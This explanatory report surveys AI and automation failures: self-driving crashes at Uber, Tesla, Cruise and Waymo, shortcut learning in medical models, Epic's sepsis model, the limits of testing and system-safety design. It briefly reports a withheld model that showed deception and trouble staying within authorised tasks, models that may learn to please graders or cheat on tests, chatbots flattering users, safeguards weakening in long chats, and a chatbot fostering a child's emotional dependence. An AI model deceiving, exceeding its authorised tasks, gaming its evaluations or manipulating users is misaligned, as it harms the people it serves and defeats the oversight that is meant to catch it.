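The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

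The NTSB calls this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television also broke Uber's rules. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control, so experience gave her reason to expect that nothing would happen if she looked away.

About five months earlier, Uber had made the job harder by reducing the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events and could also have noticed a colleague watching television. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Such infrequent checks probably missed others, so Uber had good reason to check more often.

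#### The official cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture", roughly the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation takes safety. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

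*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* incorrectly states that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the "official cause" of the crash. The NTSB identified safety culture as the source of three contributing factors, not as the probable cause.

Correcting either the operator's inattention or the software's faulty prediction would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB had a sensible reason to put the operator first, since everyone involved expected an experimental system to make mistakes and she was there to catch them. But emphasizing her role can obscure how much Uber had come to depend on her. The company had switched off the Volvo's braking, designed its own system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and removed the second crew member. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

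### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks of training, whereas Tesla sells Autopilot to ordinary drivers, who supervise it with much less preparation. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

#### The regulator's findings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

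- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to brake for;
- in 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions;
- in 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. In 59, it had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car travelling at 65 mph to cover about 480 feet. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

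The 82% figure covers only crashes, and drivers who looked up and braked in time mostly avoided one. Late braking would be common among the crashes even if nearly all Autopilot drivers were careful, so the figure does not show that most people who use Autopilot stop paying attention.

NHTSA had better evidence about the design. The drivers who crashed had passed Autopilot's attention checks, so the checks were not measuring attention very well. The agency also found that similar systems from other manufacturers let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage people from steering at all. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

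The agency concluded that a capable system with weak checks had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It said this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Misuse here means inattention, not deliberate harm. Tesla offered Autopilot as a system that drivers could safely supervise, so a crash caused by poor supervision can still count as an AI failure.

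NHTSA's evidence supports the conclusion that better checks on drivers would probably have prevented some of these crashes. The agency did not establish that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because that would require reliable crash rates and Tesla's data have large gaps. Tesla mostly learns about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

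#### Whether the recall worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent out a software update with more effective warnings. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 vehicles, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

That figure measures how many cars have the update, not whether it keeps drivers attentive. On the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened another into the update itself. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need an optional safeguard are the least likely to use it. Twenty crashes among two million cars may still be an improvement,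 but the agency gives no comparable figure for the period before the update.

#### The Benavides verdict

A Miami jury considered an Autopilot crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

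In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that a carmaker is not responsible for a reckless driver and that the verdict "defies common sense" (Gadget Review, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*). Its lawyers also objected that the jury had heard public claims about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

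Tesla appealed, and several outside groups filed arguments supporting it in July 2026. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) emphasises that the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features, and lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the $200 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

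The jury's 33% is a judgement about fault, not a measure of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash. McGee would probably have avoided the SUV if he had kept his eyes on the road. A car that noticed he had stopped watching and slowed down might also have prevented the death. Tesla's defence is strong on McGee's inattention but does not answer the criticism of the car's design, since a system that requires constant supervision has to allow for drivers who sometimes fail to provide it.

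#### The Texas house crash

A fatal crash in June 2026 first looked like a failure of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also requires a driver to watch the road. On 19 June, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA opened a special investigation three days later, though Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) noted that the system's role was unclear.

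In July, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the self-driving software, and that the car then reached more than 70 mph on a residential street. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that this suggests the software was not to blame. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).

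The pedal data make it very unlikely that the software accelerated the car into the house, but they do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake while trying to take over. If so, the switch from supervising to driving could have contributed to the crash, but nobody has established that.

The case also shows that counting crashes in which a driver-assistance system was "engaged" can mislead. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more deadly crashes for which US federal records list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. The public versions of those records omit information, so readers cannot tell whether the software made a mistake, the driver overrode it, or another vehicle was at fault. In June, a record of the Katy crash based on the driver's statement would have looked much the same.

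Other evidence against Full Self-Driving concerns the software more directly. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Condon reports that this could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. If the system cannot detect when its cameras' view is too poor, the failure starts at the first step of the chain, and the driver may have very little time to react. NHTSA is also examining 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology.

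### Cruise in San Francisco

A driverless car has no driver to become complacent about the automation, but its software must also handle the aftermath of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

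Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but here the software was no longer tracking the woman under the taxi. The human driver caused the first impact and the taxi probably had little chance of avoiding the second, but it would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it was. Cruise recalled its fleet and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary in such a case. A person in the driver's seat would probably have known that somebody was under the car, or at least got out to look.

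Cruise then made things worse by telling journalists and officials about the first impact but not clearly telling them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused it of withholding the information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, although a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

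Cruise's poor disclosure made it harder for regulators to decide whether its other cars might do the same thing, although it came after the injuries and did not cause them. It also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's own account, even when cameras have recorded the crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in its 2025 school year.

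Waymo changed its software and treated the change as a recall. It said it had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo said it had completed the update.

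Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses, had examples from its own cars and changed the software, yet the cars still did it. This suggests that a developer can't always easily prevent a failure it knows about. The update may have made violations rarer, as Microsoft's safeguards may have made failures rarer in its second chatbot, Zo. To check, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update, because a rising number of violations could simply mean that the company was running more cars.

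#### The remote operator

In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The cause depends on what question the operator received and what the operator could see. If the question was whether the bus was still loading children and the operator wrongly answered no, human error was the immediate cause and the software had correctly paused the car. If the operator only suggested a route around an obstacle, the software should have determined that the car could not take that route yet. In either case, a rule that no remote instruction could override an extended stop arm would have kept the car stopped, provided the software had detected the arm.

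Unlike Uber's operator, remote operators don't watch one car continuously, so their attention is less likely to fade over a long uneventful drive. But they join a situation halfway through and see it only through the car's cameras. They may also tend to assume that a car requesting help is being too cautious. This would be a form of automation bias if the car's request already implied that it was safe to go. No published evidence establishes that this happened in Austin.

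#### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's cars can have a poor record with school buses and still crash less often than people do. In 2025, researchers at Waymo compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

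Waymo employees did the study, so the company had an interest in the result. The estimates for human drivers are also uncertain, because people don't report every minor crash, while Waymo has to report many of its own. The researchers adjusted for this. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, but they are much rarer, so the 85% figure is less precise. Still, the differences are large enough that reporting errors are unlikely to explain all of them.

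The school-bus violations hardly affect these figures, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to the crash rate. The danger is also concentrated in a few situations. If a fleet drives a million miles, meets 200 stopped school buses and illegally passes ten of them, it fails in 5% of these encounters but may have no crashes.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so 19 violations in Austin do not prove that Waymo is worse. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus for both. However, many Waymo cars run the same software, so a fault can recur throughout the fleet until the company corrects it. A careless human driver endangers the children on one route and may drive more carefully after a ticket.

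## Tests that missed the failure

Keolis tested the Las Vegas shuttle for three weeks, Microsoft stress-tested Tay, and Google tried AI Overviews on a share of real searches. All three systems went wrong within days of launch. A poor test contributes to a failure if the developer could reasonably have run a better one and would have acted on the result, even though the test did not create the fault.

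A good average score on held-back examples can hide errors on small groups, as it did in face recognition. A more basic weakness is that the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples and share its peculiarities.

### Unfamiliar pictures

Distribution shift, the difference between the data a developer tests on and the data a system receives in use, can be large even when a person would hardly notice it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet photographs held back from training and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs.

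The same networks averaged 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's categories, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of categories is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model may do well in testing because it has found a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but not in other conditions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, it did no better than guessing, because it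 had learned to sort by position and ignore shape.

A network that had learned the shapes would have got the same score on the first test, and so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A million more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut in medical images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

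A model trained to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The reason seems to be that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

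A network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify an X-ray's source, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, though most other parts of the image also indicated the source.

To check whether the model was using the difference, the researchers drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two places.

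| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the model scored in the ordinary test and the lower it tended to score in Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the inflated scores, because the researchers set the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals themselves. The Indiana figures are less precise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Training on both hospitals may also have helped. In Indiana, the joint model scored 0.815, while models trained on just one of the hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756.

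Testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Models that differ only by chance

Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many such models. They trained 50 image networks with the same design and training data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the initial parameters.

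The networks were practically interchangeable on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs it was 2.4 points. A network two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5% of the pixelated photographs right, and one two standard deviations below would get about 15%. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

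D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their performance varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on the new one.

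For the image networks, the average drop of 56 points on pixelated photographs was much larger than the spread between networks, so choosing a better seed would have helped only a little. But if two models have the same training data and objective and only one fails, neither the data nor the objective can explain the difference. The developer could still have found the better model with a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to resemble difficult conditions of use.

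### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals ran into several of these problems with a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems included the model in its medical records software, which it supplies to more than half of US hospitals. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score is high.

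*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in this study was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and with alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%.

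The model also raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. In 183 of those 843 stays, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. An early warning could have helped these patients most, and the hospital would have had about 38 alerts for each of them.

#### Why Epic's figure was higher

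Epic had developed and validated the model on a large sample of 405,000 patient encounters. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the way Epic had labelled sepsis in the data. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these proxies learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was not the useful one.

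A later study suggests that the model was also using a shortcut. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, based on scores for 77,000 adult patients. It did so 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect a serious infection.

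The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already suspicious, such as medical tests and treatments. Unlike the metal token on the X-rays, this cue can work at any hospital, so testing the model at a second hospital might not have exposed the problem. But the cue comes too late to be of much use. The test needed to count only predictions made while a warning could still have helped a doctor.

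#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

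The last point is fair. The argument about the threshold is weaker, because the score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and the model would have missed more than 67% of cases at a higher threshold. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the AUC above 0.63, since the AUC does not depend on any threshold.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals and over time. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more patients who had sepsis, cancer or several conditions. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible explanation, since the patients had changed,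 but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released the model in 2022. It uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past records.

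In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. Counting only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the new version's AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This improves on the weakness that the 2024 study found.

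The new model still raises many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers did not measure whether the new model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, and 95 were using the new one.

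### Failures too rare to see

Even a test on perfectly realistic data can miss a fault that seldom shows itself. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

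When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the upper bound to be that low, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

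The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that one death does not make another more or less likely, that the test miles resemble the miles people will drive, and that somebody records every death. It also assumes that the car stays the same. Strictly speaking, a company that changes its software every few weeks has to restart its count of test miles each time, although most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small change.

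The standard is also very hard to meet. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. Failing to meet the standard is therefore poor evidence that a car is dangerous.

Waymo's study of 56.7 million driverless miles shows why researchers often count injuries instead of deaths. Even if no one had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate.

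Testers can run trials much faster with chatbots, but chatbots have far more users. If testers hold 10,000 ordinary conversations and see no dangerous answers, the upper bound on their rate is 3 in 10,000. For a service with 500 million users who each have one conversation a week, that could mean up to 150,000 dangerous answers a week.

Testers can do better by creating rare, risky situations instead of waiting for them, for example by putting a dummy in front of a car or asking a chatbot how to make a weapon. But they have to think of each situation first, and the test measures how often the system fails in that situation, not how often the situation arises in real use.

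### Long conversations

A test can also be too short. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

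Longer conversations would be more likely to include a harmful reply even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A tester who asks single questions will find that 99.9% of the answers are fine, but a person who receives 200 replies has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful one, since 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. OpenAI's statement suggests the true figure could be higher, because the chance of a harmful reply may rise as the conversation goes on. Testing only the first reply cannot detect such a rise. If developers train and test mainly on short exchanges, a long conversation is a distribution shift, though OpenAI did not give this as the reason.

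A chatbot may also fail without giving any single reply that a test would mark as wrong. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI chatbot. They argue that a chatbot can create emotional dependence over weeks while each of its messages stays within the rules. To find this, testers would have to judge whole conversations, or a series of them. A test for flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI lacked, might have had to do the same.

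### Incidents involving children

The same researchers collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have done. They assigned each one a main type of failure:

- 779 involved the way people or organisations deployed the system, such as offering it in a setting where it did not belong;
- 297 involved misuse;
- 196 involved the model's behaviour or another technical fault;
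- 59 involved privacy and the handling of data.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot predict most of the documented harm. In one of their cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An accuracy test would count this as one false alarm, but the harm came from sending armed officers without having a person confirm the image first.

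The counts are less conclusive than they look. The researchers recorded only the failure closest to the harm, so they could miss a model's fault if a later mistake followed it. Before the coders resolved their disagreements, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. The incidents come from public databases that rely mostly on English-language reports, which cover sudden and shocking events more than slow ones. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not check how any of the systems had scored on safety benchmarks.

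Testing could also have caught some of the deployment failures. Jiao and colleagues count Snapchat's My AI among these failures because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A *Washington Post* journalist found the problem by testing the chatbot, and its developer could have done the same before launch.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Operators can continue testing a system after release by monitoring it. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examines whether monitoring catches failures that earlier tests missed. The term describes a system that is failing while every measurement in place looks normal. In 19 of 36 public incidents (53%), no alarm went off, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

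None of the four incidents with servers and other infrastructure was silent, because a server that stops answering triggers ordinary alerts. A chatbot that invents a legal case replies as promptly as one that cites a real case, so a monitor that checks only speed and error messages will not catch the invented case.

The 53% should not be taken as a general rate. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the measuring system itself, which are silent by definition, and without them the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer reviewed a sample of 20 and agreed on the class of every one, but did not check whether an alarm had gone off. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is a poor guide to systems that learn from data. Another 14 incidents in the paper are composites that Bajaj constructed,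 and the 53% rightly excludes them.

The cases come from court documents, regulators and the press, which over-represent severe failures. Silent failures that nobody noticed are missing, so their true share could well be higher.

### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

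After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to consider blocking releases over this sort of behaviour. In this case its test found a problem before the public did, and it withheld the model at some commercial cost. That suggests such faults can sometimes be found in advance, and that companies sometimes act on them. It is unclear how serious the faults would have been in use, since the public never got the model.

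One success is also weak evidence of how often testing works. Suppose a company builds 20 models, five have a serious fault, and its tests catch four of the five. The public sees one bad release, just as it would if only one model had been faulty and the tests had missed it. The tests catch 80% of the faults in the first case and none in the second, but outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart unless the company announces which models it stopped. Companies have little reason to do so, and a model that is never released rarely produces an incident for a database to record. Almost by definition, famous failures got past whatever testing there was, so a collection of them will make testing look worse than it is.

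It is also hard to know what a company fixed after a failed test. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, though a model can also get a low rate by learning to produce what its graders approve of. Running the same outside test on the shelved version would show how far the measured rate had fallen, but not why.

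## Weak design processes inside organisations

A failed test prevents nothing unless somebody has the authority to hold back the release. OpenAI used that authority on GPT-6.1 Astra. At Uber, according to Macrae, engineers and vehicle operators could not ground the test fleet if they thought the cars were unsafe, although this was standard practice at other self-driving companies. Critics who blame a "weak design process" often have such arrangements in mind, but the phrase covers several faults:

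- no hazard analysis, so nobody searches systematically, before release, for ways the system could cause harm;
- unclear responsibility, so nobody in particular has to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- unchecked data work, so errors in collecting or labelling examples pass into the model;
- missing safeguards, such as a horn within reach of the Las Vegas shuttle's attendant;
- ignored warnings;
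- no means of appeal, so people whom the system wrongs cannot get the decision corrected.

An organisation can have all these faults without any of them causing a particular failure. The lack of a hazard analysis passes the counterfactual test only if the analysis would have found the problem and the organisation would have acted on it.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a well-known theory of how weak design processes lead to accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from her work to AI. One is that reliability and safety are different. A car-park barrier that often jams open is unreliable but harms nobody, while one that always comes down as specified is dangerous if its designers forgot about cyclists.

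Leveson argues that accidents happen when a system lacks adequate constraints on its behaviour. She uses "system" to mean the machine together with the people who run it, their managers and the regulator. Her method starts from the losses that designers want to avoid and works back to hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. The designers turn each hazard into a constraint, decide who or what will enforce it, and arrange feedback to show whether the constraint still holds.

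For the barrier, the hazard is the arm moving down while somebody is underneath. One constraint might be that the arm never moves unless the pressure strip is working. A switch that cuts the motor when a technician unplugs the strip would enforce this. The designers could have come up with that switch without thinking of bicycles or looking at the training photographs.

A person or machine controlling a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate picture of how the process works. The shuttle's attendant saw the truck coming but had no quick way to act. Cruise's taxi could act, but its software no longer tracked the woman underneath it. Uber's operator could brake, but the software did not alert her when it detected an emergency.

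Dobbe criticises AI safety research, including that of Amodei and colleagues, for concentrating on the model and its objective. Engineers might adjust a predictive policing model until its outputs meet a statistical standard of fairness. Officers could still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, and those arrests could become the next model's training data. A designer who counted the police force as part of the system might notice this.

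Appeals are also a safeguard under this approach. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went into debt and some lost their homes. If the designers had treated false accusations as a hazard, they would have needed to give families a way to contest them before having to pay.

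After any accident, somebody can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so in Leveson's theory a missing constraint explains little unless the designers could have identified the hazard beforehand. The argument that a failed system should never have been built has a similar weakness. Dobbe's evidence is also limited to examples and the record of industries such as aviation, with no comparison between AI developers who analysed hazards in this way and those who did not. Dobbe concedes that the method is hard to apply to AI systems because they are so flexible. A designer cannot list everything a chatbot might say in the way they can list the positions of a barrier's arm.

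### Data work that nobody checks

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google studied an earlier stage of the process in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). They interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses, such as health care and farming, in India, the United States and several African countries. They used the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems downstream, often much later, and found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one in a given project.

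The failures often had ordinary causes. Developers trained models on clean data and then installed them where dust, rain or a shifted camera altered the images. People without medical or agricultural training made decisions that required it. Documentation went missing, which in one project contributed to the loss of four months of medical robotics data. Interviewees said that employers and academic journals rewarded work on models far more than work on data, so there was little incentive to prevent these problems.

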